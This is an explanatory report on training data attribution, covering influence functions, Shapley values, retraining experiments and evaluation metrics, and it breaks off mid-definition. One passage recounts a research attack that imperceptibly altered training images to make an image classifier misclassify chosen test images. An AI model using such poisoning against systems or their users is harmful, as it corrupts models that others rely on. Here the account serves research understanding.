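# Influence functions, Shapley values and controlled data changes: tracing what a model learned to its training data

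## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training data?

Training data attribution is the study of how parts of a machine-learning model's training data contributed to the model's behaviour or internal state. A typical question is which documents, out of the billions in a language model's training data, led it to give a particular answer. An engineer may be looking for the data behind a fault, while a writer whose work is in the data may want to claim credit or payment. The problem is older than neural networks. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to the study of outliers in linear regression, where a single bad data point can drag the fitted line far from the other points.

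### Training in brief

A model is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together go by the symbol $\theta$. The training data consist of training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$. For an image classifier an example is a picture with its label; for a language model it is a stretch of text. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example. A language model's loss is low when the model gave high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

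$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The search uses gradient descent. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. The training program draws a batch of examples, computes the gradient on that batch, takes a step, and repeats this many thousands of times. An example affects the model only through its contribution to the gradient at steps whose batch includes it, but those steps change the parameters from which every later step starts.

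A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Most developers who publish a model publish only the last checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their intermediate checkpoints and training data. Models released this way are unusually convenient for attribution research.

The query is the test input or output that someone wants to trace to the training data. The measurement is the number, computed from the trained model, that the attribution is supposed to explain, usually the loss on the query. For example, "Why did the model answer Paris?" must be restated as a question precise enough to compute with, such as "Why is the loss on the word Paris so low after this prompt?"

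### A question about a different dataset

Attribution is a counterfactual question: what would the measurement have been if the training data had been different? The simplest version deletes one example. Let $m(\theta)$ be the measurement, $\theta_D$ the parameters after training on the full dataset $D$, and $\theta_{D\setminus z}$ the parameters after training on everything except $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

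$$m(\theta_{D\setminus z})-m(\theta_D)$$

When $m$ is the loss on a query, a positive value means that the model does worse on the query when trained without $z$, so $z$ was helping. Researchers call such an example a proponent, and one with a negative value an opponent.

Computing this number directly for every example takes $n+1$ trainings, one on the full data and one for each deletion. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct in *OLMoTrace*. Training its successor of the same size once took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 graphics processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. At that rate, retraining once per document would cost nearly nine quadrillion dollars and take some 490 million years on the same cluster.

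Random variation between training runs can also easily hide the effect of one document. Training starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that in large modern datasets, a model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several retrainings. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) gives an idea of how many training runs careful measurement requires. It covered just 50 deleted examples on GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, it needed one run on the full data and 50 runs with a deletion, for a total of 2,550 runs.

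### Three routes to an answer

One way to estimate an example's effect without retraining is to take a derivative. Each example's loss is given a weight, equal to one in ordinary training, and the derivative is the rate at which the measurement changes as that weight moves slightly away from one. Influence functions estimate this rate at a single checkpoint, using the trained model's gradients and some information about the curvature of the loss. The result is called an influence score. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions from robust statistics into deep learning in 2017. Other methods take the derivative through the whole training run. Both approaches describe an infinitesimal change in weight, so estimating the effect of deleting an example requires extrapolating in a straight line from a weight of one to zero.

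The leave-one-out effect measures what an example adds to only one set, the rest of the full dataset. If a document exists in two copies, deleting either may change nothing, although deleting both would matter. Data Shapley instead averages what an example adds to many different subsets of the data, using a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It needs a utility function that scores each subset, usually by the performance of a model trained on it. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*, which presents a software library for attribution, that the exact calculation takes $2^n$ trainings for $n$ examples. Twenty examples require more than a million.

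Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a simpler relative of the Shapley value, proposed by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, which is estimated by training models on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data. The effect of $z$ is the average loss on the query among models trained without $z$, minus the average among those trained with it. Each model helps estimate the effect of every example, so this method needs far fewer trainings than leaving out one example at a time.

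The remaining approach, which this report calls controlled data perturbation, is to run an experiment instead of scoring examples. The experimenter changes one property of the training data, holds the rest as fixed as possible, retrains the model, and compares the results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) applied this to grammar in small language models in *Under the Influence*. For reflexive pronouns, they parsed the corpus to find the sentences containing them, then trained one model with those sentences and one without. They compared how the two models rate pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on the full corpus rates the correct sentence higher, that preference came from the removed sentences. Two training runs can answer such a question for a corpus of any size, if the difference between the models is large compared with training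 noise. But the experimenter has to guess the relevant property beforehand, and a filter has to be able to isolate it. Sindlinger and colleagues concede that a model may learn a rule by generalising from other sentences, in which case no filter fully isolates the source.

| | Take a derivative | Average over subsets | Change the data and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | usually one example | one example, or one contributor's data | a group of examples that share a property |
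| Size of the change | infinitesimal | one example added to subsets of many sizes | large |
| Target | usually one trained model | the average over subsets, and with them over training runs | the average over training runs, if the budget allows several |
| New trainings | none, or a few | many | at least one or two per property |

The choice of unit matters because, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. Adding up the influence scores of every document on a topic may therefore underestimate the topic's overall effect.

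It matters just as much whether the target is one particular model or the training process in general. After an incident with a deployed model, an investigator wants to explain that model's behaviour, including the effects of chance in its training. A developer choosing data for the next model wants to know the data's typical effect across training runs. The two answers can differ greatly. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on many random subsets and compared the variance due to the random seed with the variance due to the choice of subset. For a small image classifier, the median ratio of seed variance to subset variance across queries was 3.4, so the result of a single retraining would reflect the seed more than the data. For two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

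### Resemblance and memorisation

A document can resemble an output without having caused it. OLMoTrace is a search tool that takes a response from an OLMo model and finds training documents containing the same strings of words. Liu and colleagues, who built it, warn users against reading these documents as causes of the response. If a famous sentence occurs in ten thousand documents, each is a perfect match for an output that quotes it, but deleting any one of them would probably leave the model as it was. A document that shares almost no words with the output may also have helped to shape it.

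The usual measure of resemblance is BM25, a text-search score that adds up the words a query and a document share, giving rare words more weight. It does not use the model. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 queries, once by BM25 and once by influence scores. For OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. Unrelated rankings would share 0.1%, so resemblance clearly carries some information about influence. It is still a poor substitute if the influence scores, which are also estimates, are right.

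In the everyday sense, a model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the rest word for word from the opening. This is good evidence that something like the passage was in the training data, but weak evidence that any given copy was responsible. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can complete passages that were not in their data. The researchers collected 50-token passages that their models could complete from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the data, and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages, and the researchers found near-duplicates in the original data for every one of these that they looked up. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the retrained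 models still completed about 1%, and a larger share of these were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

Feldman and Zhang also define memorisation causally, as how much more likely a model is to get an example right when that example was in its training data than when it was not. This is a leave-one-out effect in which the example is its own query. The definition does not cover whether the example affects any other query.

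### How researchers score an attribution method

According to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), checking whether the top-ranked examples look plausible is subjective and unreliable, because two pictures can look alike without one having much influence on how the model treats the other. Researchers therefore rely mostly on four kinds of measurement.

Correlation with leave-one-out retraining is the most literal test of an attribution method. The experimenter deletes some examples one at a time, retrains after each deletion, and correlates the measured effects with the method's scores. In the *LoRIF* experiment, the 50 deletions were chosen at random before any scores were computed, so the test was not restricted to examples that the methods already ranked highly. Noise is the main weakness of such tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues that,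 because of this noise, agreement with leave-one-out retraining does not guarantee that a method will be better at finding the relevant documents.

The linear datamodelling score, or LDS, deletes a great deal at once, which gives a stronger signal. Park and colleagues introduced it. The experimenter draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_k$ of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. The attribution method predicts the measurement for a subset by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it, with the sign set so that a higher sum means a higher measurement:

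$$\hat m(S)=\sum_{z_i\in S}\tau_i$$

The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions $\hat m(S_j)$ and the actual measurements $m(\theta_{S_j})$, averaged over queries. A value of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that its ranking was uncorrelated with the actual one. Between 100 and 500 trained models are usually enough to estimate it. Quirke and colleagues obtained values from 0.18 to 0.98 for four methods on the same fine-tuned GPT-2.

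The LDS is a rank correlation, so it doesn't penalise a method that overstates every effect tenfold. Its use of a sum also assumes that effects add up, and noise lowers the score. Vary and colleagues show that with $R$ random seeds per subset, and a ratio $\lambda$ of seed variance to data variance, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. With the common choice of five seeds and the image classifier's ratio of 3.4, a perfect method would score only about 0.77. Their correction estimates the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and removes it from the result.

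Retrieval tests suit cases where the true sources are already known. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) built such a test for facts, including synthetic ones, to measure whether attribution methods could pick the true sources out of a large training set. Precision is the share of the top $k$ results that are true sources. Recall at $k$ measures how often the method gets the true source into the top $k$, and mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the first true source. All of these metrics measure how well a method finds text that states the fact, which may not be the text the model learned it from. BM25 does better than gradient-based methods on some of these benchmarks and worse on others.

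The last approach is to delete the top-ranked data, retrain, and see whether the behaviour weakens. Quirke and colleagues did this with a model fine-tuned largely on biosecurity text. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, against 0.003 for a random 10%. Random deletion is a weak baseline, however. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammatical rules from sentences that do not display them, uses a harder test. It compares removing the 60,000 most influential such sentences with removing 60,000 random ones of matching length and similar word frequency, and with removing 60,000 chosen by BM25, a text-search algorithm. If the BM25 deletion did as much damage, an ordinary text search would work as well as the influence scores. Passing this test would still show only that the top of a method's ranking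 is good, because removal doesn't test the order of the data below the cutoff.

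## How does an influence function estimate the effect of one example?

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are wrong. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function of the data's distribution and took its derivative, which gives the rate at which the estimate changes when a tiny share of the data shifts to some value $x$. This rate is bounded for the median, but for the mean it grows without limit as $x$ moves away from the rest of the data, so a single extreme value can change the mean by any amount.

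Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked how far the coefficients $\hat\beta$ of a regression move when one data point is deleted. Refitting for every point would take $n+1$ regressions, but least squares has an exact shortcut that uses only the full fit:

$$\hat\beta_{-i}-\hat\beta=-\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}$$

Here $X$ is the table of all inputs, $x_i$ is the point's input, and $r_i$ is its residual, the observed value minus the predicted one. The leverage $h_i$ is the weight of the point's observed value in the model's prediction for that point. A large residual does not by itself make a point influential. In Cook's example of sixteen years of employment figures, 1956 had the largest scaled residual, but deleting 1951 changed the fit the most.

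Most machine-learning models have no exact shortcut of this kind, but they do have the derivative. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to compute it at a useful scale. Earlier experiments were small, and Koh and Liang mention one from 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

### The derivation

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss $L$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again:

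$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\big[L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives ordinary training. Each example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon=1/n$ adds a second copy of $z$, and $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes $z$ from the training data.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

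This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $\epsilon$ must also be zero. The left side depends on $\epsilon$ directly, through the multiplier, and indirectly, through the parameters. Differentiating both gives

$$\big[\nabla^2L(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon)\big]\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

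At $\epsilon=0$ the second term in the bracket vanishes. What remains there is the Hessian $H=\nabla^2L(\hat\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. Solving for the parameter change gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The chain rule then carries this change over to the measurement $m$:

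$$\frac{d\,m(\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula for any differentiable measurement, not only a loss. One example is a logit, the raw number a model assigns to a possible next token before converting it to a probability.

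To predict the effect of removing $z$, multiply by $-1/n$:

$$\tau(z)=\frac1n\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)\;\approx\;m(\theta_{D\setminus z})-m(\theta_D)$$

Signs often cause confusion in this literature. Koh and Liang's basic quantity is the derivative with respect to added weight. When $m$ is the loss on a query, a negative derivative marks a helpful example (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). The score $\tau$ has the opposite sign, so it, like the leave-one-out effect, is positive for a proponent. All the scores below use the same sign convention as $\tau$.

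### What the three factors do

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$ measures how the example's loss changes as the parameters change. At the minimum, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so removing an example with a nonzero gradient shifts the minimum. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a zero gradient, so its influence score is zero. Examples with a high loss tend to have large gradients, so outliers and mislabeled examples often rank near the top by influence.

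The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts this pull into a change in the parameters. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, a small step greatly raises the loss on the other examples, so the parameters move little. In a flat direction, the same pull moves them much further. Koh and Liang describe $H^{-1}$ as the resistance of the other training points.

The last factor, $\nabla m(\hat\theta)$, is the rate at which the measurement changes with each parameter. An example can move the parameters a long way and still score zero on a query if it moves them in a direction that leaves the query's loss unchanged.

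Koh and Liang removed some of these factors from the formula and tested it on logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the part of the gradient that depends on an example's loss, the formula overstated the influence of many images. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, although many of the 7s were actually harmful. This happened because the formula without $H^{-1}$ reduces to a weighted measure of overlap between images. Pixel values are never negative, so the overlap is never negative either, and the labels alone determine whether an example appears to help or hurt.

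The formula takes much less computation than retraining because $H$ and $\nabla m$ do not depend on $z$. One can compute $H^{-1}\nabla m$ once per query and then take its inner product with the gradient of each training example. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so large models require an approximation of $H$.

### A mean of four numbers

As a small example, we can fit a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss $\ell(x;\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 4. An influence function estimates how this fit would change if we removed the 10.

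The gradient of the loss on the 10 is $4-10=-6$. The second derivative of every example's loss is 1, so $H=1$. The predicted change in the fit is therefore $\tfrac14\times(-6)=-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the predicted change is in the right direction but only three quarters as large as the actual change.

Now take a query at 3. Its loss is $\tfrac12(4-3)^2=0.5$, and the gradient of that loss is $4-3=1$. The score of the 10 is

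$$\tau=\tfrac14\times1\times1\times(-6)=-1.5$$

The formula thus predicts that the query's loss will fall by 1.5, from 0.5 to −1, but a squared loss can't be negative. The true change is zero, since the new fit of 2 is as far from 3 as the old fit of 4. As the weight of the 10 falls gradually from one to zero, the fit moves from 4 to 2. The query's loss falls to zero when the fit reaches 3, at a weight of 3/7, and then rises back to 0.5. The formula misses this rise because it extrapolates in a straight line from the starting point.

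The prediction is wrong for two reasons. First, the formula for the change in the parameters uses the curvature of all four examples, including the 10 that was removed. The remaining three examples have only three quarters of that curvature, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the correct change of −2. Statisticians call this corrected calculation a Newton step, and it is exact whenever the loss is quadratic in the parameters. Second, the prediction ignores the curvature of the query's loss. Putting the predicted fit of 2.5 into the query's actual loss gives 0.125, which is still wrong but is a possible loss.

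Both errors shrink when each example has little weight. Suppose the dataset holds 250 copies of each of the four numbers. The fit is still 4, and the influence function estimate of the change from removing a single 10 is $-6/1000=-0.006$. The true change is $-6/999$, so the estimate is 0.1% too small. For the query at 3, the predicted change in loss is −0.0060 and the true change is −0.00599.

The same reasoning applies to regression. Cook's exact formula has the factor $1-h_i$ in its denominator, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. The influence function leaves this factor out, so its prediction for the coefficients is $1-h_i$ times the true change. For the mean of four numbers, the leverage is ¼. The average leverage equals the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples, according to Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015). With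 ten coefficients and 10,000 examples, the typical shortfall is therefore about 0.1%. When there are nearly as many coefficients as examples, the influence function misses most of the effect.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose restoring the missing factor by dividing each example's predicted parameter change by $1-h_i$. They tested this with logistic regression on image, email and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled ones came close to the results of retraining. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins show that, for logistic regression on idealised (Gaussian) data, the error in the predicted parameters for one randomly chosen example scales roughly as $d^{3/2}/n^2$, where $d$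 is the number of parameters and is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Doubling the dataset therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, while the effect itself halves.

### Editing an example instead of removing it

A variant of the formula covers a change to an example, such as a corrected label. To replace $z$ with an edited version $z'$, move weight $\epsilon$ from one to the other. Differentiating as before, and setting $\epsilon=1/n$ to complete the swap, gives

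$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac1n H^{-1}\big[\nabla\ell(z';\hat\theta)-\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)\big]$$

Suppose the 10 in the small dataset was a typing error for 4. Correcting it changes the gradient from −6 to 0, so the predicted change is $-\tfrac14\times6=-1.5$, and the new fit is 2.5. This time the prediction is exact, because the dataset still has four examples and the curvature is unchanged. The formula gave the same answer for deleting the 10. In effect, it had estimated the result of replacing the 10 with a number that the model already fitted perfectly.

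The edit can be large or discrete. No sentence lies halfway between one containing "cat" and one containing "dog", but we can give each sentence half the weight. Koh and Liang point out that the formula therefore applies to changed words and flipped labels. For a continuous input such as an image, we can also differentiate with respect to the pixels, which shows how to alter a training image to raise the loss on a chosen test image.

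They used this to attack a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish, built by training only the top layer of a large image network. The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. For 57% of those 591, imperceptibly changing one of the 1,800 training images and retraining made the model get the test image wrong. Changing ten training images worked for all but one of the 591.

### What the formula assumes

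Each step of the derivation depends on a condition that a real model may not meet.

- The training loss has a unique minimum. If it has several, retraining without $z$ may end up at a different one for reasons that have nothing to do with $z$.
- Training reaches that minimum. The derivation starts from a gradient of zero, and a model whose training stopped early does not have one.
- The loss has second derivatives and the Hessian has an inverse. A model with more parameters than examples usually has directions in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss, and then no inverse exists. Even a unique minimum is no guarantee: $\theta^4$ has one at zero, where its curvature is also zero.
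- The change is small enough for a straight line to describe its effect. Removing the 10 from four numbers fails this condition badly, although the other three hold.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first three conditions if the training program runs long enough. Its loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions, so practitioners add a small number to the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which is called damping. The result is better understood as an estimate of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function.

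### Koh and Liang's checks and early uses

Retraining a convex model on the same data always gives the same parameters, so random seeds add no noise when testing the formula's predictions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that it got wrong. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on that test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. But they tested only images with large predicted effects, so they could not have found an influential image with a small predicted effect.

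The formula needs second derivatives, which is a problem for a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink and no curvature on either side of it. Applied directly, the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. Koh and Liang replaced the kinked loss with a smooth approximation when computing the scores but left the trained model unchanged. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was then 0.95, and 0.91 with a much looser approximation.

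"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also reports a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. That is encouraging, but each retraining started from the existing parameters and ran for 30,000 further steps. The test measured how one model responds to losing an example, which can differ from the effect of training from scratch without it.

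Most early applications of influence functions were in debugging. In one, researchers trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data. Three of the four children who remained had been readmitted, so the model wrongly classified many children in the test set. Its coefficients gave little hint of the cause, as 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when the researchers calculated influence scores for a wrongly classified child, the scores of the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as large as the next-largest score.

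In another experiment, they flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and estimated each email's influence on the model's loss on that same email. Checking the emails with the highest influence first found the wrong labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

The scores also differed between two models that gave the same correct answer. Koh and Liang compared their dog-and-fish network with a support vector machine that classified images by their pixels. For a test image of a fish, the support vector machine depended on training images with similar pixels, while some of the training images that most helped the network were of dogs.

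### Adding up scores over a group

The score for removing a group $G$ is the sum of its members' scores, because every score uses the same $H$ and $\hat\theta$, and the gradients, which are the only part that differs, add up. The 100 examples with the largest predicted joint effect are therefore the 100 with the highest scores, and finding them doesn't require searching through all possible sets.

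The sum leaves out interactions, however. With $w_i$ for the weight of example $i$, a more accurate expansion of the group's effect begins

$$\sum_{i\in G}\tau(z_i)+\frac12\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in G}\frac{\partial^2m}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}+\cdots$$

The terms with $i\neq j$ describe how removing one example alters the effect of removing another. Influence functions drop them all.

In the dataset with 250 copies of each number, each 10 has a score of −0.006 for its effect on the fit, which is accurate to 0.1%. The 250 scores add up to −1.5, but removing every 10 changes the fit by −2. The first removal moves the mean by 0.006, and the last moves it by 0.0107 because fewer numbers are left. More accurate individual scores wouldn't close the gap, since the exact leave-one-out effects also add up to only about −1.5. This is one way a group can have a larger effect than the sum of its members'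 individual effects, as Hammoudeh and Lowd observed.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested on real data how accurately summed influence scores predict a group's effect. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Many of the groups were deliberately coherent, such as clusters of similar points. The summed scores were often far from the actual effects and usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. In a separate test on sentences written by crowdworkers, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of each worker's sentences was between 0.77 and 0.86.

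The mathematics does not guarantee such a good ranking. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the summed score and the more accurate Newton step had opposite signs, and they could not fully explain why summed scores worked so much better on real data. For convex models, summed scores are therefore a reasonable way to decide which groups to test by retraining, but a poor estimate of the effect's size.

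## What do influence functions measure when a neural network breaks their assumptions?

For convex models with plenty of data, the influence score of a single example is close to the actual effect of retraining without that example. Neural networks break most of the assumptions behind the formula, and their scores often disagree with retraining. Researchers have disagreed about whether these scores are wrong or are good estimates of some other quantity.

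### How a network breaks the derivation

Many networks have more parameters than training examples, so many different settings of the parameters fit the data equally well. The result of retraining without an example can then depend on where training starts, as a model with two parameters and two examples shows. Let example A have the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-4)^2$ and example B the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1-3)^2$. Training on both gives $\theta=(3,1)$, where both losses are zero. Without B, every pair of parameters that adds up to 4 is a minimum. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ then ends at $(2,2)$, the nearest such pair. If it starts from the trained parameters $(3,1)$, it stays there, because they already add up to 4.

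The influence function also predicts no change, because the gradient of B is zero at $(3,1)$. This prediction is right if retraining starts from the trained parameters (a warm start), but wrong if it starts from fresh ones (a cold start).

Without B, the model also has a flat direction, because raising $\theta_1$ and lowering $\theta_2$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The curvature in that direction is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. If the curvature is close to zero but not exactly zero, the inverse exists, but the formula divides by a tiny number and can predict a very large movement.

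Away from a minimum, the curvature can be negative in some directions. The formula divides by the curvature, so a negative value reverses the predicted movement. In those directions, the formula predicts that deleting an example would make the model fit that example better.

Developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. Suppose training on the 1,000 numbers with a mean of 4 (250 copies each of 1, 2, 3 and 10) stopped when the fit was 3.5. If we delete one 10 and then train to the end, the fit rises by 0.494, to 3.994. The extra training causes the whole rise and hides the effect of the deletion, which lowers the mean by 0.006.

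### The fragility finding

There was little early evidence that influence functions work on neural networks. Koh and Liang had tested one network with about 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a range of larger networks and concluded that the method is often unreliable.

They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements small enough that they could use a tiny network and compute its exact Hessian. After 60,000 training steps, they deleted one example at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from the trained parameters. For the top sixth of the training examples, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 for one trained without it. The Hessian of the network without weight decay had no inverse, so they added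 damping of 0.001. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with an approximation made little difference, so approximation was not the main cause of the low correlations.

Basu and colleagues used the 40 highest-scoring training images for each test image of a handwritten digit. For the test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.83 for one with 44,000, and 0.24 for ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Most correlations for the highest-loss image were above 0.6, and three of the five networks had higher correlations without weight decay.

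The result also depended on the choice of test and training images. For the smallest digit network, rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlations dropped sharply when the experimenters replaced the highest-scoring training images with images around the 30th percentile. A test restricted to top-ranked examples, like Koh and Liang's, therefore makes influence functions look more accurate than they are for the rest of the dataset.

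For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. As a control, Basu and colleagues continued training for the same two passes through the data without deleting anything, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. The effect of a single deletion would be hard to detect against a change that large, so the low correlations may reflect the retraining more than any flaw in the scores. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the reason for the fragility still unclear and re-examined the procedures used to validate the scores.

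### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters and retraining from the trained ones.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
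- The non-convergence gap comes from the extra training that an unfinished model receives when someone retrains it.
- The linearisation error comes from using a straight line to describe a curved response.
- The solver error comes from multiplying by the inverse curvature matrix only approximately.

To measure them, the researchers turned retraining into an influence estimate one change at a time. They began with a cold start, switched to a warm start, added the penalty, removed the effect of extra training, and so on. After each change, they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data had moved, using 20 randomly chosen deletions per model. The table gives the average distances for some of the models. The outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

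| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, digits | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
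| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, newspaper text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

(An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. AlexNet and ResNet-20 are image classifiers.)

The three gaps accounted for nearly all of the disagreement in every network, including those trained on regression tasks and on CIFAR-10. Not every gap was large in every model. For AlexNet trained on digits, the proximity gap was smaller than the solver error. The transformer, the only language model in the study, had the largest non-convergence gap and the only sizeable linearisation error.

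Bae and colleagues treat each of the three gaps as a difference between two equally valid retraining problems, and avoid calling it an error. Their argument is strongest for the non-convergence gap, because nobody who asks about the effect of an example wants to include the effect of training for longer. It is weaker for the warm-start gap, because a developer who plans to train the next model from scratch needs the cold-start answer.

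### The proximal Bregman response function

If influence functions for networks don't estimate the result of retraining, what do they estimate? Bae and colleagues' answer is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Write $\theta^s$ for the trained parameters, whether or not training has finished, and $f(x_i,\theta)$ for the network's output on example $i$. The PBRF is the solution of this problem as the extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$ varies:

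$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nD_i\big(f(x_i,\theta),f(x_i,\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

The sum replaces the training loss. It penalises changes to the network's predictions, using a measure called the Bregman divergence. With $\ell_i(u)$ for the loss on example $i$ when the output is $u$, the divergence is

$$D_i(u,u^s)=\ell_i(u)-\ell_i(u^s)-\nabla\ell_i(u^s)^\top(u-u^s)$$

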